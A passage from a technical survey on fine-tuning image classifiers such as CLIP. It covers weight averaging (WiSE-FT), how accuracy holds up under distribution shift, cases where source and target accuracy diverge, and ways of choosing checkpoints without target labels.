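Here θ₀ is the zero-shot weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is the mixing coefficient, between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.2 that fine-tuning raised to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no longer to run.

When fine-tuning has changed only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP has the larger margin between its top two classes on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model has the larger margin on ImageNet photographs. The average therefore tends to follow the model better suited to the image. There is no equally simple explanation when fine-tuning has changed all the weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging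 probably works here because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights and accuracy stays high all along the line between the two sets of weights.

The table gives the results at α = 0.5 for two sizes of CLIP.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 53.0% | 49.8% | 77.6% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 81.3% | 70.9% | 49.6% | 36.7% | 65.6% | 46.3% |
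| ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 72.8% | 57.3% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 53.9% |
| ViT-L/14@336px, zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 68.5% | 77.6% | 89.0% | 60.9% |
| ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 79.8% | 57.9% |
| ViT-L/14@336px, WiSE-FT | 86.8% | 79.5% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 89.4% | 64.7% |

The averaged model is more accurate than either of the two models it combines on every set. Its largest gains over ordinary fine-tuning are on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, where fine-tuning had lowered accuracy the most.

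Results vary more for other pretrained models. For ALIGN, an image-text model similar to CLIP, averaging raised mean target accuracy from 75.0% to 78.4% but lowered source accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3%, so someone using source validation would not choose the averaged model. For the stronger BASIC-L, the averaged model's mean target accuracy was 83.4%, above the fine-tuned model's 76.3% but below the zero-shot model's 84.1%.

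### Choosing the mixing weight

The mixing weight raises the same problem as the choice of checkpoint, because source and target accuracy peak at different values. These are the results for ViT-B/16, with the target mean taken over all five shifted sets:

| α | ImageNet | Target mean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 49.8% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% | **80.1%** | **54.6%** |
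| 0.40 | 80.5% | **63.5%** | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 52.2% |
| 0.70 | **82.6%** | 60.6% | 75.2% | 47.4% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% | 65.6% | 36.7% |

Selecting α by source accuracy gives α = 0.70. Mean target accuracy is then 2.9 points lower than at α = 0.40, and ImageNet-R accuracy is 4.9 points lower than at α = 0.25. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the target. Using 0.5 here loses only half a point, but they chose it after seeing results on these same test sets.

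They also stopped fine-tuning at various points and found that, at the same source accuracy, the resulting models had lower target accuracy than the averaged ones. Training for fewer epochs or with a lower learning rate did not match averaging either. The only alternative that did was a running average of the weights over the course of training. Averaging can therefore produce better models than any checkpoint from a fine-tuning run.

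WiSE-FT's advantage may be small when training data is scarce. With 16 ImageNet photographs per class, WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 scored 72.4% on ImageNet, 78.5% on ImageNet-R and 49.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Liu and Kong's epoch-3 checkpoint, from the same CLIP model and the same number of photographs, scored 72.6%, 78.1% and 49.4%.

### Hyperparameters that source accuracy can't rank

The choice of learning rate can affect target accuracy much more than source accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten epochs with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. Source accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two runs, while target accuracy differed by as much as 8 points.

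Tuning by source accuracy can also lower target accuracy. Raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 8 under distribution shift. A team that tunes by source validation would choose the higher rate, and therefore a checkpoint from the less robust run. Averaging makes the choice of learning rate less important, because applying WiSE-FT to the run at 0.00003 recovered the lost target accuracy.

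### Later tests of the two methods

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) repeated the WiSE-FT comparison with CLIP ViT-B/16. Its averaged model scored 82.5% on ImageNet, 75.1% on ImageNet-R and 47.6% on ImageNet-A. On the two target sets, ordinary fine-tuning scored far lower (65.6% and 36.6%), while the zero-shot model scored higher (77.6% and 50.1%). The averaged model's scores are close to those that Wortsman and colleagues got at α = 0.70, where source accuracy is highest, so a larger mixing weight may explain why it no longer beats the zero-shot model. All three models scored 0% on adversarial examples.

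Evidence conflicts on whether averaging with the zero-shot model helps when that model is weak. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, zero-shot CLIP has a target score of only 15.5 (macro F1, which weights all species equally). Wortsman and colleagues still found that averaging raised the fine-tuned model's score from 39.9 to 46.1. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), equal mixing improved every method tested on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but on iWildCam the methods did better without it.

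Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested both methods with little training data. They counted a method as an improvement only if its effective robustness and relative robustness were both positive. With CLIP on iWildCam, WiSE-FT was the only method that clearly helped with both small and full training sets. On Camelyon, a set of tissue scans from different hospitals, LP-FT and other methods often helped with the full training set but failed with about 3,000 or 15,000 images. WiSE-FT with CLIP was the exception. Singh and colleagues selected checkpoints by source accuracy. They acknowledge that this may not select the best checkpoint for the target, but defend the practice as common and fair to all methods.

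*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) also reports that training the full model on limited data often reduces performance notably, even with LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues' training sets had at least 20,000 images.

*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) adds support for the underlying theory. It studies models that many parties train together and then fine-tune separately, each on its own data. On DomainNet, models whose features changed more during fine-tuning lost more accuracy on the other parties' data. LP-FT reduced the change and outperformed the other fine-tuning methods in the comparison.

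Newer methods try to preserve target accuracy during fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes several, including FLYP and CaRot. FLYP keeps CLIP's original task of matching images to text and turns the class labels into captions. CaRot penalizes the model when its predictions differ from those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's own, so some of the averaging happens during training.

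### ImageNet-RIB and the effect of richer pretraining

In most of these tests, researchers fine-tune a model on ImageNet and treat the other sets as targets. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark of eight sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and three made by altering ImageNet photographs. The researchers fine-tune a model on one set, measure how its accuracy changes on the other seven, and repeat this for each set. The score is the average change in percentage points.

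The table shows ViT-B/16 models after ten epochs of fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.001. All had already trained on ImageNet after their initial pretraining. The second column is their average accuracy on the eight sets before the new fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy before | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
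| ImageNet-21K | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 | −21.6 |

The two models with the richest pretraining had the highest accuracy before fine-tuning and the lowest after it, about 23%, compared with 44% for the ImageNet-1k model. LP-FT barely helped them. These models already had a good ImageNet head before fine-tuning, so a poor starting head can't explain the drop. Hwang and colleagues don't know the cause, but they found that small fine-tuning sets make it worse. Even fine-tuning on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images lowered the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 32.5 points, while it raised the ImageNet-1k model's by 2.9.

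Much of the collapse depends on the training settings. With a different optimizer (AdamW) and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points, though this was still more than the models pretrained on ImageNet data lost. Subtracting the loss from its starting accuracy gives about 57%, slightly ahead of the ImageNet-21K model and well ahead of the ImageNet-1k model. Richer pretraining therefore led to larger losses under both settings, but it lowered final accuracy only under the harsher one.

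Source validation did not prevent the collapse. When Hwang and colleagues held out a fifth of each fine-tuning set and chose the epoch with the best accuracy on that held-out data, the LAION-2B model lost 40.4 points of target accuracy, slightly more than after a fixed ten epochs. Changing WiSE-FT's mixing weight to α = 0.1, an average weighted 90% toward the pretrained model, reduced the drop from 21.6 points to 2.4. The researchers found this value by searching on the target sets, so this was oracle selection.

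## Cases where longer training raises target accuracy or source accuracy fails to predict it

The early peaks in target accuracy described so far came from fine-tuning pretrained models. The experiments below, on other data, show that target accuracy can keep rising long after source accuracy has levelled off, and that models with higher source accuracy sometimes do worse on the target. Early peaks and the usual link between source and target accuracy are therefore not universal. None of these experiments used ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, so we can't infer from them when accuracy peaks on those sets.

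### Late peaks on unseen combinations

In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) tested networks on new combinations of familiar objects and viewing conditions. Their source images include every object and every condition, but only some of the pairings. For example, the source might show a toy dolphin under red and white light and a cup under green and blue light. The target would then include the dolphin under green light.

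Sakai and colleagues built four datasets this way, with digits in nine positions, toy vehicles, computer-rendered cars seen from ten directions, and household goods under five kinds of lighting. For each dataset they varied the share of pairings in the source, which gave 12 cases. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for 100 epochs, by which point source accuracy had leveled off, and compared it with one trained for 1,000. They call the longer training late stopping. Averaged over five runs, it raised target accuracy in 9 of the 12 cases, by up to 22.2 points. Ordinary early stopping would have ended these runs near epoch 100, while effective robustness was still rising.

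For both run lengths, the researchers used oracle selection, picking the learning rate with the highest target accuracy in a separate trial. A team with only source images might therefore not get the same gains.

The runs were also shorter than their epoch counts suggest. The household-goods set has 800 training images, so 1,000 epochs process 800,000 images, fewer than one epoch of ImageNet-1k. With batches of 32, that is 25,000 weight updates, about as many as in Xiao and colleagues' ten-epoch fine-tuning runs. On the larger digits set, 1,000 epochs process about as many images as 42 epochs of ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet run may therefore already include the stage at which such late gains appear.

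Sakai and colleagues suggest that the gains come from neurons that respond to one kind of object whatever the viewing condition. Across all their experiments, a score for this property correlated with target accuracy at 0.89. But the evidence is weak for late stopping. The score rose in only 6 of the 12 cases, and target accuracy improved in 5 of those 6 and in 4 of the other 6.

Of the four ImageNet sets, ObjectNet is the most similar to these tests, because it also shows familiar objects from unusual angles. Drawings are less similar, because the ResNet-18 had seen every lighting condition on some object, while a network trained on ImageNet has seen very few drawings of anything.

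### Optimizers and Colored MNIST

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp adjust each weight's step according to its recent gradients. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared five optimizers using more than 20,000 models and checked whether training beyond the early-stopping point helped or hurt.

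Further training raised target accuracy on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset where the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five. In the standard version, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that recognizes every digit is right only 75% of the time. Each digit also has a colour, which matches the label in about 85% of source images but only 10% of target images. Source validation therefore favours models that rely on colour. With all five optimizers, the models with the highest source accuracy scored about 10% on the target, compared with 50% for guessing.

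With Adam, training past the early-stopping point lowered source accuracy and raised target accuracy. With SGD, it changed neither. Naganuma and colleagues attribute the Adam result to overfitting, because the network goes on to memorize the training labels, including the flipped ones, and relies less on colour as a result. The higher target accuracy doesn't mean that the network learned to recognize digits, since even random changes to its answers will raise the accuracy of a model that is right only 10% of the time.

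Naganuma and colleagues treat Colored MNIST as an exception. On PACS and Office-Home, two sets of photographs and artwork, further training that lowered source accuracy also lowered target accuracy.

The choice of optimizer can also affect target accuracy without much changing source accuracy. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, SGD with momentum and Adam had similar source accuracy. Among the models with the highest source accuracy, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group of comments classified least accurately) averaged 50.1% with momentum and 33.1% with Adam.

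Naganuma and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet from random weights and tested them on the Backgrounds Challenge, which uses photographs with replaced backgrounds and was the test closest to the four ImageNet sets. The best models from the two optimizers had the same source accuracy, but the best target accuracy was 80.1% with momentum and 77.9% with Adam. These results compare separate models, so they don't show when target accuracy peaked during training.

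### Wide scatter and inverse relations on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 contains small images of lymph-node tissue, which a model classifies by whether they show a tumour. The source images come from some hospitals and the target images from another. Miller and colleagues found that it did not follow their linear trend between source and target accuracy. Models with about 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% on the target hospital, no better than guessing, to 95%. Choosing between two such models by source accuracy could therefore lose up to 45 points of target accuracy.

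In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, with ten new seeds, to produce 1,000 ordinary models. For nearly all of the ten networks, models with slightly higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy.

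The differences in source accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained models that were deliberately different from one another. They trained 24 copies of the last layer together and minimized

L = L_classification + λ × L_diversity

The second term sums, over all pairs of copies, how closely their gradients with respect to the input features align, so the penalty pushes each copy to use different features. In these models, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell, and the decline was much easier to see.

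These diverse models show that the same features can support classifiers with lower source accuracy and higher target accuracy. They are weak evidence about checkpoints from an ordinary run because the researchers chose the penalty strength to produce a wide range of source accuracies. The 1,000 ordinary models are more relevant, but their inverse trend covers only a narrow range.

Teney and colleagues then tested five other datasets with standard training methods, recording both accuracies after every epoch. They report inverse relations of varying strength on four:

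- Sorting the abstracts of research papers by subject, with source and target from different years, gave a clear trade-off.
- So did Waterbirds, an artificial set in which the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds is reversed in the target.
- On CivilComments, source and target accuracy usually peaked at different epochs when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. With a linear probe, the trade-off was minimal.
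- On yearbook portraits from different periods, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

On the fifth dataset, hospital records, the relation was mostly positive. Some of the trade-offs may look larger than they are, because Teney and colleagues marked the epochs with the highest source and target accuracy in each run, and these will often differ by chance when the curves are noisy. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the target score was the lowest accuracy on any group, so the trade-off may partly be between common and rare groups of examples.

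### How earlier studies could have missed inverse relations

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how they chose their models. Suppose retraining raises the source accuracy of two networks from 98.0% to 98.3%, while target accuracy falls from 90% to 88% for network A and from 70% to 68% for network B. Within each network, target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. But researchers who kept only the last checkpoints would see two models with 98.3% source accuracy and very different target accuracies, and would conclude that the two measures are unrelated.

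They showed this with their own Camelyon17 models. When they kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line and the inverse trends were no longer visible. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same vertical pattern in a large 2022 study and concluded there was no trade-off.

Selecting models by source accuracy has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for source accuracy and then reported no correlation between source and target accuracy. All the methods had reached 98% to 99% source accuracy, which left almost no variation in which a correlation could appear.

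The criticism is convincing for studies that compare only tuned or finished models, but it doesn't account for all the evidence for the linear trend. In Miller and colleagues' epoch-by-epoch tests, even checkpoints with poor source accuracy followed the trend. Inverse relations therefore occur on some datasets but not others, and nobody knows how common they are.

### Features that predict the label only in the source

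Teney and colleagues explain the inverse relation with a linear model that predicts a number y. A simplified version has two features. The first, x, has the same relation to y in the source and the target. The second, s, follows y closely in the source but less closely in the target:

y = x + e

s = y + α × n

Here e and n are independent random noise with variance 1, and α is larger in the target than in the source. Suppose the model predicts (1 − b) × x + b × s, where b is the weight on the unreliable feature. Its mean squared error is then

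(1 − b)² + α² × b²

With α = 0.5 in the source, training moves b towards 0.8, where the source error is lowest. The table shows the error for several values of b, with the lowest errors in bold.

| Weight b on s | Source error (α = 0.5) | Target error, mild shift (α = 1) | Target error, larger shift (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | **0.80** |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.52** | 1.00 |
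| 0.6 | 0.25 | **0.52** | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | **0.20** | 0.68 | 2.60 |

Teney and colleagues' theorem compares a model that lacks such a feature with one that has it. Adding the feature always lowers source error, and raises target error if the feature's noise changes enough. In this example, α has to exceed about 1.22 in the target for target error to rise. Under the mild shift, the model that uses s has lower error on both source and target (0.68 compared with 1.00), even though s has become less reliable.

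The rows in between show what would happen if b grew gradually during training. Under the larger shift, target error would fall at first and then rise, while source error kept falling. This resembles Camelyon17, where target accuracy rose with source accuracy and then declined.

### The order in which features are learned

Features that work only in the source can make target accuracy peak early or late, depending on when the model learns them. If the model first learns features that work everywhere and later adds source-only ones, target accuracy should peak early. If it learns the source-only features first, target accuracy may improve late in the run, as the model learns more reliable ones.

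*Accuracy on the wrong line* says that models commonly learn features that work only in the source first, because these are often simpler and therefore easier to learn. It adds that these features can overshadow the more complex ones, so the late improvement in target accuracy may never come. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves a lower limit on how much a model relies on a source-only feature. The limit applies only if few enough training examples break the pattern, as photos of cows away from grass do, and these exceptions must be even rarer when the feature is weaker.

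The late gains in Sakai and colleagues' experiments would fit this account, but the researchers did not track which features the networks learned first. Their source data also might not contain any misleading feature, since an object can appear in only a few poses without those poses distinguishing it from other objects.

### Label noise

*Accuracy on the wrong line* finds that source and target accuracy were negatively related only when some features worked in the source alone and the models also memorized wrong labels. Its main test used satellite images of 30 kinds of site, and the researchers added a link between region and label to the source. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks of different types and sizes, with and without random label noise at a rate of 0.5.

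- Without noise, source and target accuracy had a positive relation.
- With noise, the relation was negative among networks that fit every training label.
- With noise, it stayed positive but was weaker among networks that did not fit every label, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size.

The proposed mechanism is that the network can fit a wrong label only by giving weight to features unrelated to the task, because useful features don't predict that label. This may do little harm on source images, but a shift that changes many of those unrelated features can change the network's prediction.

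The paper proves this for a linear classifier that uses m irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. For a source image that the model classifies as positive, the probability that the shift makes it negative is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = m × (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against the weights, σ is the random variation in the shift, and C is the highest score of any source image. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant features with weights of size 1, γ is 0.2, σ is 0.5 and C is 10. The shift then lowers the score by 20 on average, enough to reverse a score of 10. The formula gives Γ = 2, so the answer changes at least 86% of the time. With 200 such features, Γ is 9 and the answer almost always changes.

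In a simulation with 20% label noise and 300 features, only one of them useful, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. At the same noise rate, a larger set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them. Without label noise, larger training sets raised both accuracies.

This seems to conflict with Naganuma and colleagues' finding that memorizing noisy labels raised target accuracy on Colored MNIST. *Accuracy on the wrong line* also tested a version of Colored MNIST, and source and target accuracy became negatively correlated at high noise. But its target data only weakens the link between colour and label, while Naganuma and colleagues' target data reverses it. When colour is misleading, a model that relies on it less can gain accuracy even if it relies on noise instead.

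ImageNet also has wrong labels, but far fewer than the satellite experiment had, and ordinary ImageNet runs usually end well before the network fits every training label. Label noise may matter more when fine-tuning a large model for many epochs on a few thousand images, because the model can easily memorize them.

### What a positive trend says about a benchmark

If features that work only in the source are common, it is odd that higher source accuracy goes with higher target accuracy on so many benchmarks. One explanation is that such features do little harm in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues instead that most benchmarks can't detect the harm. Its authors' reasoning has three steps:

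1. A test of whether models rely on an unreliable feature must change that feature enough for reliance on it to lower target accuracy.
2. If it does, models that gain source accuracy by using the feature should lose target accuracy, so the strong positive trend should disappear.
3. Most of the leading benchmarks still show the trend, so they are poor tests of such reliance.

The linear example shows why this is plausible. Using s would raise a model's score on a benchmark with the mild shift, so a researcher might conclude that s is harmless. The same model would do badly under the larger shift. The paper recommends looking for data in which a real event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual associations. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, lead author Olawale Salaudeen objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees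 that a model will be accurate in use.

The best reply is that a benchmark can measure target accuracy well even if it is a poor test of reliance on a feature. If models that use the background are the most accurate on a team's own images, the team has no practical reason to avoid them. It would also be circular to accept only benchmarks without a positive trend and then cite them as evidence that source accuracy is a poor guide. The satellite experiment raises a further difficulty, because its source data had an artificial link between region and label, yet the trend was still positive without label noise. The paper's defenders could answer that the shift was too mild for reliance on the region to do much harm, but then the presence of an unreliable feature is little guide to how much it will reduce accuracy.

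Both sides can be right because they address different questions. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R broadly follow the positive trend, so by the paper's argument a high score on them is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on texture or backgrounds, though it is still good evidence that the model can classify sketches and paintings like those in the test. The trend on these sets does not support using source validation under a very different shift, such as a new hospital's scanner.

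Even when source and target accuracy rise together across a whole target set, the set can contain groups of images, like those Salaudeen and colleagues found, on which higher source accuracy predicts lower target accuracy. A team whose own images resemble such a group could lose accuracy by choosing the model with the best source accuracy, even if the published trend for the whole benchmark is strong.

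## Choosing a checkpoint without target labels

A team that doubts the usual link between source and target accuracy still has to choose one checkpoint to deploy. How well it can choose depends on whether it has only source images or also has labelled images from another shift, unlabelled target images, or a small labelled sample of the target.

### DomainBed's selection criteria

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a training method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings and checkpoints. They built DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. One domain serves as the target and the others as the source. They compared three criteria:

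- Training-domain validation holds out a fifth of the images from each source domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is source validation, and it assumes that target images resemble source images.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model several times with the same settings, each time without one of the source domains, and scores it on the missing domain. The settings with the best average score then train a final model on all the source domains. The assumption is that the target differs from the source domains much as they differ from one another.
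- Oracle selection uses labelled target images.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods. The table shows average target accuracy for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for learning features that support the same classifier in every source domain. The last column excludes Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which colour is a misleading cue.

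| Criterion | Ordinary training | IRM | Ordinary training, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 68.7% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.2% | 70.7% |

IRM is less accurate than ordinary training under source validation but more accurate under oracle selection, so the selection criterion determines which method looks better. Nearly all of IRM's improvement comes from Colored MNIST, where oracle selection raised its accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%.

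Leave-one-domain-out validation does much worse than source validation overall, and most of the gap again comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the two methods differ by less than a point. A team that trains only on ImageNet has a single source domain, so it can't use leave-one-domain-out validation without collecting more data.

Outside Colored MNIST, oracle selection helped ordinary training most on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, where it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied oracle selection only to the last checkpoint of each run, so these gains come from choosing better settings. Choosing among checkpoints as well might have raised accuracy further.

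### Why no source-only rule always works

In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that no rule based on source data alone can pick the best checkpoint for every possible target. The proof requires only two checkpoints that label one image differently, such as a drawing that one labels "goldfish" and the other labels "lemon".

1. Imagine a target that consists only of this drawing, with "goldfish" as the correct label. A has 100% accuracy and B has 0%.
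2. Now imagine a target that consists of the same drawing, with "lemon" as the correct label. B has 100% accuracy and A has 0%.
3. The source images and the saved checkpoints are the same in both cases, so a source-only rule makes the same choice in both. Whichever checkpoint it picks, it is wrong for one of the targets. Other checkpoints from the run don't help, because none of them can give both answers.
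4. A rule that chooses at random has the same probability of picking A in both cases. That probability would have to be 100% for the first target and 0% for the second.

The problem doesn't depend on artificial labels, such as counting a goldfish as a lemon. Two checkpoints, A and B, usually each get some images right that the other gets wrong. Which one is more accurate on the target depends on whether the target has more images that only A gets right or more that only B gets right, and the source data may fit both possibilities equally well.

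The theorem rules out a guarantee that a source-only rule will work well on all targets. Such a rule could still work well on the shifts that people meet in practice, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### Ranking near-best checkpoints by their probabilities

Liu and colleagues propose accuracy-constrained selection, which keeps every checkpoint whose source accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best. It then ranks these by the quality of their predicted probabilities on held-out source images, measured by negative log-likelihood and class-wise calibration error. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class, so a confident mistake raises it sharply. Class-wise calibration error compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the images to which a model gives an 80% probability of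 "dog" should show dogs.

The rule rescales each measure so that the best eligible checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It then picks the checkpoint whose larger rescaled error is smallest. In this invented run, it picks checkpoint 2:

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Rescaled errors | Larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6% | 0.50 | 3.8 | 0 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
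| 2 | 83.8% | 0.52 | 3.4 | 0.20 and 0 | **0.20** |
| 3 | 84.0% | 0.60 | 4.0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The accuracy limit is essential. In about 95% of runs on Office-Home, choosing by calibration error alone selected the untrained starting checkpoint, which had a target accuracy of about 2%. This checkpoint was well calibrated because it guessed among 65 classes with low confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 540 fine-tuning runs with 51 checkpoints each, using five training methods on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. They developed the rule on PACS, so the 360 runs on the other two datasets are the fairer test. Compared with source validation, the rule improved the predicted probabilities on the target. Mean target accuracy was 0.21 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so the effect on accuracy could be zero.

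The average also doesn't show the large losses in some runs. In 76 of the 540 runs (14.1%), the rule's checkpoint was at least one point less accurate on the target than the one source validation picked. The two methods picked the same checkpoint in 276 runs, so all 76 losses were among the other 264, a rate of 29%.

Source accuracy was almost useless for ranking checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best. Its average rank correlation with target accuracy in that range was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.07 on Terra Incognita and 0.14 on PACS. Noise must be part of the reason, since the range is so narrow. Taking the earliest checkpoint in the range instead lowered mean target accuracy on PACS from 80.7% to 80.0%, so the early peaks seen in some fine-tuning runs don't justify stopping early as a general rule.

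### Averaging part of a run

A team can also combine checkpoints. *SWAD* (2021), short for stochastic weight averaging densely, builds on a method that averages weights saved at regular intervals late in training. The aim is to find a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss. *SWAD* argues that models at flat minima do better on new domains.

SWAD averages the weights from every update within a part of the training run, selected using the source validation loss. The averaging begins when this loss stops improving and ends when it starts to rise, which leaves out undertrained and overfitted models. WiSE-FT averages only the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

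In 180 new runs on Office-Home, Liu and colleagues tested an approximation that averaged the weights of checkpoints saved 100 updates apart. Mean target accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for their own rule and 60.9% for source validation. This gain was larger than any they got by choosing a single checkpoint, and the method uses no target data. However, the result comes from one dataset and depends on recomputing the batch normalization statistics on source training images. Batch normalization layers store running statistics of the features, which no longer fit once the weights have been averaged. Without the recomputation, accuracy fell to 48.4%.

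### Scoring the shape of the features

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, look for signs of robustness in the features a checkpoint computes for source images. For each class, they take 100 images and link two of them if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. They then compute three signals from the resulting network of links:

- The "torsion" signal measures the overall complexity of the network. It is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which images are linked and how strongly.
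- Curvature measures local regularity. For two linked images, it compares where short random walks from each of them end up. If the walks end close together relative to the length of the link, curvature is high.
- The topological signal counts defects such as loops and disconnected pieces.

TopoGeoScore is a weighted sum of these signals and two terms that measure disagreement between the first two. It learns the weights without target data. Lower scores predict higher target accuracy. Rotating the features or adding slight noise should barely change the score, while shuffling the labels or features should make it worse.

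The main test used 21 checkpoints from one ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was −0.945, and it selected the same checkpoint as oracle selection. The torsion signal alone also selected that checkpoint, so the test doesn't show that a team needs the more complicated score. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest artificial corruptions, the selected checkpoint's accuracy was 0.4 points below that of the best checkpoint.

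The main results compare TopoGeoScore only with other geometric scores, not with source validation. This omission is serious because source validation might have done just as well. Miller and colleagues found that source and target accuracy rise together during CIFAR-10 training from random weights. Any measure that changes steadily during training will also correlate with target accuracy if target accuracy rises steadily. In a separate test on a network of research papers, Hazratian and colleagues found that one topological measure's correlation with target accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.37 after they controlled for the epoch and source accuracy.

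For ImageNet, they compared only five finished models on artificially corrupted photographs. They also acknowledge that no source-only score can detect a shift that doesn't appear in the source features. The score is worth testing on fine-tuning runs where source and target accuracy peak at different checkpoints, but there is little reason yet to prefer it to source accuracy.

### Labelled images from another shift

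A team that needs to classify sketches may have labelled paintings but no labelled sketches. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on whether such substitutes help. It reports on more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks and compares 172 pairs of source and target sets.

Among measures that use only source images, accuracy predicted target accuracy best, ahead of calibration, adversarial robustness and accuracy on artificially corrupted copies. Accuracy on other shifted sets of real images predicted it even better, and Wenzel and colleagues found this measure the most reliable way to select a model. Source calibration did not predict target accuracy, which may explain why Liu and colleagues' rule improved probabilities without clearly improving accuracy.

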